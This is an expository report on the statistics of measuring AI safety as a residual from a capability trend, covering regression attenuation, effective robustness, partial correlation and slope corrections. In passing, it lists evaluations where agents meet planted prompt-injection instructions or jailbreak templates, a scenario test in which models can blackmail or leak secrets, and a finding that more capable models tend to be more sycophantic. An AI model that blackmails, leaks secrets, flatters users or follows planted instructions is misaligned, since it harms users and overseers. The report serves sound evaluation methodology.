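# Statistical pitfalls of measuring AI safety as a residual from a capability trend

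## How a capability-adjusted safety score is calculated

Safety benchmarks are standard tests of how an AI model behaves in situations where it could do harm, such as whether it refuses a dangerous request or repeats a popular falsehood. Capability benchmarks test what a model knows and how well it reasons. Across many models, the two kinds of score often move together. When a safety score rises, the developer may have found a better way to make models safe, or may just have trained a more capable model that does better on nearly every test. A capability-adjusted safety score is an attempt to distinguish between these explanations. An analyst collects both scores for many models and fits the usual relation between them. Each model's adjusted score is the difference between its safety score and the usual safety score at its level of capability.

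*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared safety benchmarks with a combined score from 12 capability benchmarks. It used a rank correlation, which is 100% when two tests put the models in the same order and −100% when the orders are opposite. For chat models, the correlation with the combined score was 81.2% for TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and 82.2% for ETHICS, a test of everyday moral judgement. Four of the 12 capability benchmarks correlate less strongly than that with the combined score, even though they are part of it. On this evidence, TruthfulQA ranks models much as another capability test would. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

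Whether to adjust for capability, and which way the adjustment moves scores, depends on the benchmark. On a test of sycophancy, the habit of repeating a user's preferred answer, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of −66.8% with capability, meaning that more capable chat models tended to do worse. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models turn to dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular rating of general quality. Capability therefore accounts for about 1% of the variance in safety on that benchmark, and adjusting for it changes almost nothing.

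### Fitting a line and taking the residual

Suppose that five invented models have the capability and safety scores in the table below. On a chart with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical, each model is a point, and the points climb from lower left to upper right. Regression on one predictor means drawing the straight line that fits these points best:

predicted safety = intercept + slope × capability

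The slope is the number of safety points the line rises for each extra point of capability. The intercept is the line's height at a capability of zero, and usually has no meaning of its own. The standard method, least squares, chooses the slope and intercept that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The slope is calculated by multiplying each model's difference from the average capability by its difference from the average safety score, adding up these products, and dividing the total by the sum of the squared capability differences. Here that gives 600 / 1,000 = 0.6. The line must pass through the point of averages, capability 50 and safety 63, so the intercept is 63 − 0.6 × 50 = 33.

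| Model | Capability score | Safety score | Predicted safety | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 52 | 51 | +1 |
| B | 40 | 55 | 57 | −2 |
| C | 50 | 66 | 63 | +3 |
| D | 60 | 65 | 69 | −4 |
| E | 70 | 77 | 75 | +2 |

The last column gives each model's residual, which is its safety score minus its predicted safety score. Ranking the models by residual changes their order. C and D are one point apart on the safety benchmark but seven points apart after adjustment, because D, which scored 65, has a capability score ten points higher than C's. Model A has the lowest safety score of the five but is slightly above the trend.

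The residuals of the models used to fit the trend add up to zero, so each residual depends on which models are in that set, called the panel. Adding five very safe models to the panel moves the line and makes the original five look worse, although they haven't changed. By construction, the residuals also have no linear relation to the capability score within the panel, so they show only the part of safety that doesn't rise and fall with capability. If the developers of the most capable models also put the most work into safety, the effect of that work becomes part of the capability trend and doesn't appear in the residuals.

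The same subtraction works for any pair of benchmarks. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) applies it to two capability tests, taking each model's score on graduate-level science questions minus the score that a line predicts from its coding results. The paper uses the difference to describe where a model falls relative to other models, without claiming to explain why, and safety residuals should be interpreted the same way.

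### Effective robustness: the residual in image recognition

Researchers working on image classifiers faced this problem some years before it became pressing for language models. A classifier's accuracy usually drops on photographs collected differently from those it was trained on, and many papers cited higher accuracy on the new photographs as evidence that they had made classifiers more robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, objected that a better classifier does better on both sets. In their example, one model scores 80% on the original test and 75% on the shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores one point higher on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops by 14 points between the two tests, compared with five for the first.

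Their remedy was effective robustness, the accuracy on shifted data beyond what a baseline trend predicts from accuracy on the original data. In the notation of Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, the effective robustness ρ of a model f is

ρ(f) = acc_out(f) − β(acc_in(f))

where acc_in is accuracy on the original test, acc_out is accuracy on the shifted test, and β is the baseline, a function that turns the first accuracy into an expected value of the second. Suppose that β gives 68% for a model at 80% and 82% for a model at 90%. The two models in the example then have an effective robustness of +7 and −6 points.

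To estimate the baseline β, Taori and colleagues used 78 of their 204 models, the ones trained only on the standard training set with no treatment meant to make them robust. They converted both accuracies to the logit scale, which stretches proportions near 0 and 1 and made the trend straighter, and then fitted a line by least squares. To get ρ, they converted the line's prediction back to an ordinary accuracy and subtracted it from the actual accuracy.

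Fitting the baseline only to untreated models prevents treated models from shifting it, so the residual measures distance from what ordinary training delivers. Safety research has no obvious equivalent of this untreated group, because nearly every chat model on the market has had some safety training. A trend fitted to chat models therefore describes average safety effort, and a residual of zero means that a model is as safe as usual, which may not be very safe.

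Image recognition had a second advantage, which is that its trends are very tight. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) fitted a line to the results of 219 ImageNet models, and the line accounted for 99.6% of the variance in accuracy on a re-collected test set (on the probit scale, a close relative of the logit). In the paper's experiments on smaller images, changing model size, training time or the amount of training data moved models along the line and hardly ever off it. When the trend is this tight, even a distance of one or two points from the line can be meaningful, and the best of the accurate models that Taori and colleagues list was only 2.1 points above the baseline. But trends are this tight only for some pairs of datasets. For tissue images from a new hospital, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere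 from about 50% to 95% on the new one. A baseline fitted to such scattered data predicts little of a model's score, so subtracting it adjusts for very little.

A model can also have a high residual and still perform poorly. Andreassen and colleagues followed pre-trained models through fine-tuning and saw effective robustness peak midway and then vanish, while accuracy on both tests kept improving, so the checkpoint with the best residual was not the best model. To catch this problem, Taori and colleagues also reported relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy that a treatment causes. On a test built from video frames, models trained against adversarial images had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5. The training had lowered their ordinary accuracy so much that their expected shifted accuracy was very low, and they beat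 it. A safety treatment that damages a model's general ability can raise its residual in the same way, which is a good reason to report the unadjusted score alongside it.

### From benchmark scores to a capability score

The horizontal axis is a single accuracy for an image classifier, but researchers have to define general capability for a language model. Ren and colleagues built their measure in three steps, separately for 27 base models, which have only learned to continue text, and for 26 chat models.

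The calculation began with a table that had a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and Winogrande (common-sense puzzles about pronouns). Each column was standardised by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not dominate.

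The next step was to extract the first principal component, a weighted sum of the 12 standardised scores whose weights are chosen to make the sum vary as much as possible between models. The squares of the weights must add up to one, because otherwise the variation could be increased without limit by using larger weights. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, the weights all have the same sign and the sum works as a measure of general ability. The component captured 78.3% of the variance in the base models' scores and 70.8% in the chat models'. Each model's value on the component is its capability score, which for chat models ranged from −7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. Zero is the panel average, so the scores are meaningful only relative to the panel. The panel consisted of open-weight models from 2024 and earlier, and eight of the 26 chat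 models belonged to the Qwen-1.5 series.

Finally they turned every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, and computed its rank correlation with the capability score.

The paper reports correlations but no residual for any model. A correlation describes how a benchmark behaves across one panel of models. It can show that TruthfulQA mostly tracks capability, but not whether a particular model is more truthful than others of similar capability. A residual gives each model a number for that comparison, but calculating it also requires a slope in score points and a decision about the shape of the trend. Ren and colleagues were doubtful of metrics that control for capability because researchers had proposed some in earlier robustness work and later papers had moved away from them. They preferred benchmarks with little connection to capability.

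Some evidence supports using a composite of this kind for capability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, found that tests of the same capability concept rank models consistently, while tests that share a safety label often do not. The paper does not conclude that the safety tests are bad, since a safety concept may have several dimensions. But the inconsistency does mean that a residual applies only to the benchmark it came from, so subtracting the capability trend from a TruthfulQA score does not produce a measure of safety in general.

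### Partial rank correlation

Models that do well on one safety benchmark may also do well on another only because capable models do well on both. Partial correlation tests for this by removing the effect of capability from each score and correlating what remains. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* to study language models during fine-tuning. At each checkpoint, they measured accuracy on the task's own test set and on several unfamiliar ones. For each unfamiliar set, they fitted a curve that predicted its accuracy from accuracy on the task's own set. They then subtracted the predictions from the measured accuracies and correlated the residuals of one unfamiliar set with those of another.

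The rank version replaces scores with ranks before fitting, so that a few extreme scores cannot dominate and any steadily rising relation counts equally, whether straight or curved. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes three steps: ranking the models on both tests and on capability, with tied models sharing the average of their ranks; regressing each set of test ranks on the capability ranks; and taking the rank correlation of the two sets of residuals. The next table applies these steps to models A to E, with 1 as the lowest rank. The ranks on the second test, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), are invented.

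| Model | Capability rank | Safety rank | Jailbreak rank | Safety residual | Jailbreak residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | −0.1 | −1.4 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 5 | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 3 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

Before adjustment the two tests have a rank correlation of 0.8. The rank correlation of the residuals is 0.5, so part of the agreement came from capability and part did not. An older convention takes the ordinary correlation of the same residuals, which here comes to 0.75. It has a closed formula, where r is the rank correlation between two columns, S is safety, J is jailbreak resistance and C is capability:

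partial r = (r_SJ − r_SC × r_JC) / √((1 − r_SC²)(1 − r_JC²))

With r_SJ = 0.8, r_SC = 0.9 and r_JC = 0.6, the numerator is 0.26 and the denominator is 0.35. Five models are far too few for either figure to be reliable, and the gap between the conventions shrinks on larger panels. Wang and colleagues compared the conventions for three associations on 18 models and found differences of at most 0.08.

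A partial correlation is a way to check residuals, not to score individual models. If the part of a safety score that remains after adjusting for capability is unrelated to any other safe behaviour, it may be mostly noise.

### The design of the 2026 audit

Much of the recent evidence on how these adjustments perform comes from Wang and colleagues, who audited four benchmarks for AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as e-mail or a web browser. They used each benchmark's official code to run up to 22 models, released by nine developers in 2024 or 2025. They also collected three outside criteria, which are results from tests outside the four benchmarks, to see what the safety scores could predict.

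| Test | What the model does | Size | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | labels stored records of agent behaviour as safe or unsafe | 571 records | 21 |
| InjecAgent | works with tool outputs that contain planted instructions | 300 items | 22 |
| AgentHarm | receives harmful tasks with several steps | 44 behaviours | 19 |
| AgentDojo | works in a simulated workplace with planted instructions | 100 items | 5 |
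| Criterion: τ²-bench | completes simulated retail service tasks | 40 tasks | 20 |
| Criterion: misalignment | can blackmail or leak secrets in fictional scenarios | 100 decisions | 21 |
| Criterion: jailbreak | receives forbidden prompts inside three jailbreak templates | 50 prompts | 22 |

The jailbreak safety criterion overlaps with what AgentHarm measures, so the two should agree. The task success criterion is not a safety measure, so a safety score that still predicted it after adjustment might still be measuring capability. The paper calls the misalignment criterion exploratory.

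The audit's capability score is the mean of two standardised results, which is simpler than a principal component. One result comes from a fixed set of 500 MMLU questions and the other from the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. The auditors ran both tests themselves under one protocol instead of relying on the developers' published figures. The composite covers static knowledge but not planning or tool use, so the audit adjusts safety scores only for static knowledge.

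In July 2026 they extended the panel to 41 models with capability scores, from 12 developers. They collected the misalignment and jailbreak criteria for the new models, bringing the totals to 40 models for misalignment and 41 for jailbreaks. They did not repeat task success for the new models, and they ran none of the four benchmarks on the full extended panel. They describe all their analyses as exploratory because they planned each stage after seeing the previous stage's results.

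### A running example with known answers

Real panels have one great drawback for anybody who wants to know how often residuals mislead: nobody knows the right answer. An invented population does not have this problem. Let true capability C have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation (SD, the typical distance from the mean) of 20, and let each model's safety score be

S = constant + 0.6·C + u + noise

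The constant sets the general level and cancels out in comparisons between models. The term u is the safety that capability does not explain, which the residual is meant to estimate. The noise is chance variation in a single test run, such as which questions the benchmark contains and how the model happened to answer. Both u and the noise are independent of C and have a mean of zero. The SD is 5 for u and 4 for the noise.

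Suppose one model has C = 80 and u = −3, and another has C = 50 and u = +5. Ignoring noise, the first model's 30 extra points of capability add 18 points to its safety benchmark score, and its lower u subtracts eight. It therefore scores 10 points higher than the second model, but its residual is eight points lower. A capability advantage of just over eight points is enough to offset a one-SD disadvantage in u.

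Variances of independent parts add, so the safety scores have a variance of 12² + 5² + 4² = 144 + 25 + 16 = 185, of which capability supplies 78%. The correlation between C and S is 0.88, somewhat higher than the 81.2% and 82.2% that Ren and colleagues found for TruthfulQA and ETHICS. If an analyst knew both C and the line exactly, removing the capability trend would leave a variance of 41, of which 25, or 61%, comes from u and the rest from noise. That is the highest share of u that a residual from a single test run can have here.

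The residual measures u only if several conditions hold. The capability score must measure C accurately, because errors in it flatten the fitted slope and leave some of the effect of capability in the residual. The fitted trend must have the right shape, because fitting a straight line to a curved relationship produces residuals across whole ranges of capability that have nothing to do with u. The same trend must hold for all the models, regardless of developer. Safety scores must not be near an upper or lower bound, because a model already at 100% can't score higher even if its u is higher. The panel must have enough models to estimate the trend and a wide enough range of capability, and its models must not have been selected for their safety results.

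## Noise in the capability score flattens the trend

A capability score usually comes from a single run of a few hundred questions, and a different set of questions would have given each model a slightly different number. Write the score as

X = C + e

where C is true capability, as in the running example, and e is the error. For now, suppose that e has a mean of zero and is unrelated to C, to u and to the noise in the safety test. Some models are then lucky and others unlucky, and it's natural to expect the luck to cancel out over a large panel. For the slope of the trend it doesn't. Random error on the horizontal axis makes the fitted line too flat on average, and some of the effect of capability stays behind in the residuals.

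### Why the slope shrinks

The least-squares slope is the covariance of X and S divided by the variance of X. (The covariance is the average product of two scores' differences from their means.) Because e is unrelated to everything that makes up S, adding it to C leaves the covariance at β·var(C), where β is the true slope. But the variance of X is var(C) + var(e), which is larger than var(C) alone. So

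fitted slope = β·var(C) / (var(C) + var(e)) = λβ

where λ is the reliability of the capability score. The shrinking is known as attenuation. If the error in the running example has an SD of 10, then λ = 400/500 = 0.8, and the slope falls from 0.6 to 0.48.

A model usually needs some luck as well as high capability to score 90. If C and e are normally distributed, models with X = 90 have an average true capability of 82 and an average error of +8. Their safety scores average 0.6 × 32 = 19.2 points above the panel mean, while a model with a true capability of 90 would be expected to score 24 points above it. Models that score 10 have an average error of −8, and their safety scores average 19.2 points below the mean. The fitted line passes through the averages of both groups, so its slope is 19.2 / 40 = 0.48 instead of 0.6.

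The line still passes through the point of averages, so a flatter line has a higher intercept. The intercept is too high by β(1 − λ)μ, where μ is the mean capability, or 0.6 × 0.2 × 50 = 6 points here. In *The Same Problem by Different Names*, Fontanari and Santos (2026) derive the biases in slope and intercept and show that neither depends on noise in the safety score, which is on the vertical axis. That noise scatters the points and makes the slope less certain, but it doesn't bias the slope.

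More data doesn't help, because λ depends only on the size of the error relative to the true spread. With a thousand models, the analyst gets a very precise estimate of 0.48. A more flexible trend doesn't help either. Ting (2026), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, trained a small neural network on 1,000 noisy points from a straight line, and its predictions shrank towards the mean by the same factor as those of a linear regression. When the error was as large as the true spread, both underestimated the slope by half.

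Noise also shrinks correlations, though by less. In the running example, the correlation between capability and safety is multiplied by √λ, so it falls from 0.88 to 0.79. *Safetywashing* used such correlations to identify benchmarks that mostly track capability. Random error in its capability score would make a benchmark look more independent of capability than it is.

### What stays in the residuals

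Subtracting the flattened prediction from the safety score gives the residual

r = u + β(1 − λ)(C − μ) − λβe + noise in S

The analyst wants to estimate u. The next term is the part of the capability effect that the flattened line leaves in the residual, and the one after it lowers the residual of models that were lucky on the capability test. With λ = 0.8, the leftover effect is 0.12 points of safety for each point of true capability above the mean. A model with C = 90 and u = 0 gains 4.8 points of apparent safety, and one with C = 10 loses 4.8. The SD of u is 5, so capability alone can make an ordinary model look about one SD safer than its peers.

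| SD of error in X | λ | Fitted slope | Apparent gain at C = 90 | Share of residual variance from u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0 | 61% |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 51% |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 4.8 | 36% |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 12.0 | 22% |

The bias is most troublesome when comparing groups of models. Suppose one group has a mean capability of 40 and another 60, and u is the same on average in both. The second group's residuals will be 2.4 points higher on average. If that group consists of newer models trained with a new safety method, the method will appear to have added 2.4 points of safety beyond what capability explains. Averaging over many models in each group removes the luck and the test noise, which makes the spurious difference look more convincing.

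Plotting the residuals against the capability score won't reveal a leftover trend, because least squares chooses the slope that makes this plot flat. The models that score 90 have an average capability of 82 and an average error of +8. The leftover capability effect raises their residuals by 0.12 × 32 = 3.84 points, and the penalty for luck lowers them by 0.48 × 8 = 3.84 points. These two effects cancel at every value of the score X but not at a given value of true capability C, and the residuals in the running example have a correlation of 0.29 with true capability.

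Plotting the residuals against a second capability test can reveal the problem, provided that the two tests' errors are independent. If noise has flattened the trend, the residuals would rise by about one point for every ten points on the second test. A flat result is reassuring only if the second test is reasonably accurate and the panel is large.

All of this assumes a positive trend. When β is negative, the leftover term changes sign and capable models look less safe than they should. With a slope of −0.6 and the same error, a model with C = 90 loses 4.8 points. This probably applies to sycophancy, because Ren and colleagues found that more capable chat models tended to do worse on it. A noisy capability score would make the strongest models look unusually sycophantic for their level of capability.

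Restricting the panel to frontier models makes the attenuation worse, even though comparing similar models might seem fairer, because the true spread in capability shrinks and the error doesn't. If the true SD among frontier models is 10 instead of 20, λ drops to 0.5 and the fitted slope to 0.3. A model ten points above the panel mean then gains 3 points of apparent safety, compared with 1.2 in the broad panel. The total contamination in the residuals is smaller because capability varies less, but more of it follows true capability. The correlation between residuals and C rises from 0.29 to 0.39.

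### Three sources of error in a capability score

How serious this is for real panels depends on λ, and λ depends on which errors the analyst counts.

Item-sampling noise comes from the choice of questions. A model that does well on one sample of 500 MMLU questions might do slightly worse on another. Wang and colleagues estimated this noise by randomly splitting each capability test's questions into two halves, scoring every model on both and correlating the results. Over 50 such splits, the average correlation was 0.93 for MMLU and 0.95 for GPQA. Half a test is noisier than a whole one, so they applied the standard Spearman–Brown correction, which turns a half-test correlation h into 2h/(1 + h). This gave 0.96 for MMLU and 0.97 for GPQA.

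Their standard errors give nearly the same answer. The typical standard error was 1.6 points for MMLU and 3.3 for GPQA, while the models' scores had SDs of 8.7 and 18.2 points. Reliability is one minus the squared ratio of standard error to SD, or about 0.97 for each test. At a reliability of 0.96, the slope in the running example would be 0.576 instead of 0.6, and a model with C = 90 would gain about one point. If question sampling were the only source of error, most analysts could ignore it on a panel this diverse.

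Run-to-run noise is the variation in a model's score across repeated runs on the same questions. Some of it comes from independent errors on single questions. These lower the agreement between the two halves of the test, so the split-half estimate of reliability already includes them. The rest raises or lowers the score of a whole run, for example because of the prompt wording or the way a provider serves the model. Such a shift affects both halves equally, so the split-half method counts it as a real difference between models. If these shifts had an SD of 3 points on MMLU, the actual reliability would be about 0.85, but the split-half estimate would still be 0.96.

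The audit can't measure how large the shifts are, because it ran each model only once on each test, and few other evaluations can either. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) notes that benchmark scores depend on prompt wording and on the choice of scoring model. None of the benchmarks it compared separated out the variance due to prompts or to temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) applies the corresponding distinction from psychology between internal consistency (agreement among the items of one test) and test–retest reliability (agreement between separate occasions). The audit's figures measure internal consistency.

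One result in the audit suggests that differences in test conditions can matter a great deal. The auditors first used the MMLU and GPQA scores that developers had published, then ran both tests themselves. They checked the scores with a principal component analysis, looking at MMLU's loading, which measures how strongly a test is tied to the component. The loading was 0.42 with the published scores and 0.74 with the new ones, and the auditors had set a minimum of 0.6 in advance. The loadings can't be converted into reliabilities, because the analysis combined safety and capability scores from only 18 models. But the models were the same both times, so the jump is hard to explain unless the published scores contained a good deal of noise or inconsistency.

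Measuring the wrong capability is probably the largest source of error for AI agents, and the hardest to quantify. The audit's composite leaves out tool use and planning. If an agent's safety score depends on its ability to plan, even a perfectly reliable knowledge test is an inaccurate measure of the relevant capability. In the running example, suppose knowledge has a correlation of 0.9 with C. Then knowledge doesn't explain 19% of the variance in C, and the residuals contain 27 units of capability variance, almost as much as the 28.8 left by a random error with an SD of 10. Adding more knowledge questions wouldn't remove any of those 27 units.

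Some evidence suggests a gap at least this large. On 20 models, the composite had a rank correlation of +0.60 with success on the simulated retail tasks in τ²-bench, which require planning and tools. Part of the shortfall is noise, since each model attempted only 40 tasks in one run. Broadening a capability score to include missing abilities can also introduce new errors. Wang and colleagues tried to add a tool-use test, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, to the composite, but in their pilot the test rewarded strict call syntax.

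This kind of error also tends to be similar for models from the same developer. If a developer trains heavily on textbooks, its models' knowledge scores may each overstate their general capability by five points. Their residuals will then all be 2.4 points too low, and averaging over the developer's models won't remove the error.

### False findings after adjusting for capability

Researchers often want to show that a safety score predicts something that capability doesn't, which psychologists call incremental validity. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) showed in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* how easily a noisy control variable produces false findings.

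"Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think" begins with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. In a simulated set of 120 days, the two had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature brought it down to −0.02, as it should. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, left a statistically significant correlation of 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, controlling for the ratings left a spurious correlation 92% of the time.

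Adjusting for a noisy capability score also leaves a correlation between two safety benchmarks that are related only through capability. Suppose a second benchmark has the same slope, SD of u and noise as the one in the running example, but an independent u. The raw correlation between the two is 0.78. Adjusting for true capability, C, would reduce it to zero. Adjusting for the noisy score, X, leaves residuals that each have a variance of 69.8, of which 28.8 is shared capability variance, so their correlation is 0.41. Using a standard approximation, I estimate that this correlation would be significant at the 5% level about four times in ten with 20 models, and about three times in four with 40.

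Larger samples make the problem worse because they make the leftover correlation easier to detect. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated false positive rates for tests meant to have a rate of 5%. With a reliability of 0.8, the rate was 7% for 30 cases and correlations of 0.6, and 25% for 30,000 cases and correlations of 0.2. With a reliability of 0.4, the rates in those two settings were 12% and 76%. Very low reliability causes fewer false positives than moderate reliability, since a test that measures almost nothing can't produce significant results. The rates usually peaked at reliabilities between 0.3 and 0.7.

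A related error occurs when two scores each predict an outcome after controlling for the other, and a researcher concludes that they measure different things. If both are noisy measures of the same thing, with reliabilities of 0.8 and a true correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, the researcher would wrongly reach this conclusion more than 65% of the time with 300 cases. A benchmark labelled "safety" could therefore pass this test alongside a capability benchmark even if both measure capability.

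Wang and colleagues warn that error in the capability tests can weaken their adjusted correlations, but it can also inflate them, as the example above shows. An imperfect control moves the correlation only part of the way from its raw value to its properly adjusted value, so the result is too high if the raw value is the higher of the two and too low if it is the lower. This error probably has little effect on the audit's largest adjusted correlation, +0.72 between AgentHarm and jailbreak safety. The composite correlated at only +0.08 with jailbreak safety on the original panel, so static knowledge that the control missed can explain little of the result, although an ability that the composite omits could still contribute.

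### Correcting the slope

The safety and capability scores alone are not enough to determine how much of the spread in the capability scores is measurement error. Every correction therefore needs outside information, such as repeated measurements or an assumed error variance.

The simplest correction is to divide the fitted slope by λ. In the running example, dividing 0.48 by 0.8 restores the true slope of 0.6. Fontanari and Santos show that this works for both positive and negative slopes, without knowing the noise in the vertical score. They contrast it with a clinical correction that assumes patients don't change between two measurements and so pulls the slope towards one. That method is unsuitable for safety trends because it can give badly wrong results when the true slope is zero or negative.

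Dividing by λ assumes that the errors are random and unrelated to everything else, and that λ is the reliability for the panel being analyzed. A reliability estimated on a diverse panel doesn't apply to a narrow one. For a model that answers 90% of 500 MMLU questions correctly, the standard error is about 1.3 points. In a panel of such models whose scores have an SD of 3 points, λ would be roughly 0.8, even though the audit found 0.96 for the same kind of test.

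Since λ is rarely known with certainty, Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis over a range of assumed reliabilities. Suppose one model scores 30 points higher than another on capability and 16 points higher on safety. With the uncorrected slope of 0.48, the more capable model's residual is 1.6 points higher. At an assumed λ of 0.9, the slope becomes 0.53 and the residuals are equal. At 0.8, the more capable model's residual is 2 points lower. An analyst therefore needs to know whether λ is above or below 0.9 to tell which model is safer for its capability.

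The right correction also depends on the units of the capability score. Many researchers rescale their scores to have an SD of one. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (Jerzak and Jessee, 2026) shows that the slope then shrinks by √λ instead of λ, because rescaling compresses the scores that the error had spread out. In the running example, one SD of true capability is worth 12 points of safety, and one SD of the measured score is worth 10.7. Dividing 10.7 by 0.8 instead of √0.8 gives 13.4, which is too steep. Rescaling doesn't change the residuals of the uncorrected fit, but using the wrong correction factor would change those of the corrected fit.

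Jerzak and Jessee also describe how extra control variables interact with the error. Suppose an analyst adds the release date to the regression, and it accounts for three quarters of the variance in C. The remaining variance in C is 100, equal to the error variance, so the capability score's coefficient shrinks by half. The date's coefficient absorbs much of the missing effect, and a reader might conclude that newer models are safer for reasons other than capability.

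Deming regression takes a different approach. Ordinary least squares treats every departure from the line as vertical, while Deming regression allows for horizontal departures too, and weighs them according to the ratio of the two error variances. If q is the vertical variance around the line divided by the horizontal error variance, and V_S and V_X are the variances of the two scores, the slope is

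[V_S − qV_X + √((V_S − qV_X)² + 4q·cov(X, S)²)] / (2·cov(X, S))

In the running example, V_S = 185, V_X = 500 and the covariance is 240. The vertical variance around the trend is 41, of which 25 comes from u and 16 from test noise, and the horizontal error variance is 100. The correct q is therefore 41/100 = 0.41, which gives a slope of exactly 0.6. But an analyst who thinks of q as a ratio of measurement errors would leave out u and set q = 0.16. The slope would then be 0.67, which makes capable models look less safe than they are. To choose q correctly, the analyst must already know how much models differ in u, which is what the residuals were supposed to measure.

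To estimate how much noise has flattened the trend, an analyst using simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) adds simulated noise to the capability scores, refits the trend and records the slope, then repeats this with larger amounts of noise. *Methods for adjusting for covariate measurement error in flexible modelling* (2026) describes the usual next step, which is to fit a quadratic curve to the slopes and extend it back to zero error variance. In the running example, the slope is 0.48 with the original error, 0.40 with twice the error variance and 0.34 with three times. A quadratic through these values reaches 0.58 at zero error, close to the true 0.6.

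SIMEX is useful for complicated models with no known formula for the bias. It still requires the original error variance, which determines how far back to extrapolate, and a curve of the right shape. In the frontier panel, where λ = 0.5 and correction is most needed, the slopes are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15. The quadratic reaches only 0.45, recovering half of what the error removed.

Residuals are still noisy when the slope is exactly right. After correction, the residual in the running example is u − 0.6e plus the noise in S. The correction removes the leftover capability effect and the spurious 2.4-point difference it caused between the two groups. But it also gives more weight to the error in each model's capability score, and u accounts for 32% of the residual variance, slightly less than the 36% before correction. Correcting the slope therefore improves comparisons between group averages,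 but finding the error in a particular model's score requires measuring that model better. The joint models covered later in the report handle the uncertainty more completely.

### Errors that affect both scores

So far the error in the capability score has been unrelated to the error in the safety score. That assumption often fails when both tests use the same software, prompts or provider. If a provider cuts off long answers, for example, a model may lose points on both. The fitted slope then becomes

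(β·var(C) + k) / (var(C) + var(e))

where k is the covariance of the two errors. If the errors in the running example have a correlation of 0.5, k is 0.5 × 10 × 4 = 20 and the slope is 0.52. Dividing by 0.8 would give 0.65, an overcorrection. If capability had no effect on safety at all, the shared error would still produce a small positive slope. A negative k flattens the trend further.

In epidemiology, *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* lists this problem as an exception to the rule that random error biases results towards zero, and gives the example of people who report both exposure and illness on one questionnaire. Shaw and Shepherd (2026), in *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates*, describe how one wrong diagnosis date in a medical record can cause errors in several variables. The methods they review for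 errors in both variables use a subset of cases with accurate data. In their main example, a nurse checked the records of 996 out of 10,335 mothers and children. The equivalent for AI models would be to retest some of the panel much more thoroughly on both capability and safety, though a subset of 20 or 40 models would be very small.

Errors in the safety score can also depend on capability. On InjecAgent, the proportion of valid outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100% across models, and Wang and colleagues found that it had a correlation of +0.55 with capability. Llama-3.1-8B produced only 116 valid outputs out of 300. It resisted the attack in 32% of those, but its score would be 74% if every invalid output counted as safe and 12% if every one counted as a successful attack. The rule for counting invalid outputs affects the scores of weak models far more than those of strong ones, so it changes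 the slope, and correcting for noise in the capability score would not reveal this.

### When the flattened line is the right one

Correcting the slope makes predictions worse when they are based on the measured score rather than on true capability. Suppose a new model scores 90 on the capability test, and a company wants to predict its safety score before running the safety benchmark. In the running example, the flattened line gives the best prediction, 19.2 points above the mean. The corrected line predicts 24 points above the mean, which is too high because the true capability of a model that scores 90 is usually below 90.

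Westfall and Yarkoni draw the same distinction between predicting an outcome from particular measurements and making claims about what those measurements represent. A residual from the uncorrected line shows whether a model is safer than other models with the same score on the same test, which may be enough for somebody choosing among models on a leaderboard. The claim that a developer's models are safer than their capability explains is about true capability, C, so it needs a correction or a more accurate test.

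The uncorrected line is valid for prediction only while measurement conditions stay the same. If a longer test reduced the error SD from 10 to 5, the right slope for prediction would rise from 0.48 to 0.56, and the old line would underpredict the safety of high-scoring models. For a new panel with a narrower range of capability, the right slope would be lower.

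## Models chosen for extreme residuals fall back when measured again

Most people read a leaderboard to find the safest or worst models, and luck plays a larger part in those extreme results than in the middle ones. An extreme residual is usually due partly to chance, which pushed in the same direction as the model's real qualities. If somebody repeats the tests, the real qualities remain but the luck changes and averages zero, so the selected models tend to land closer to the trend. This is called regression to the mean, and it happens even if no model has changed.

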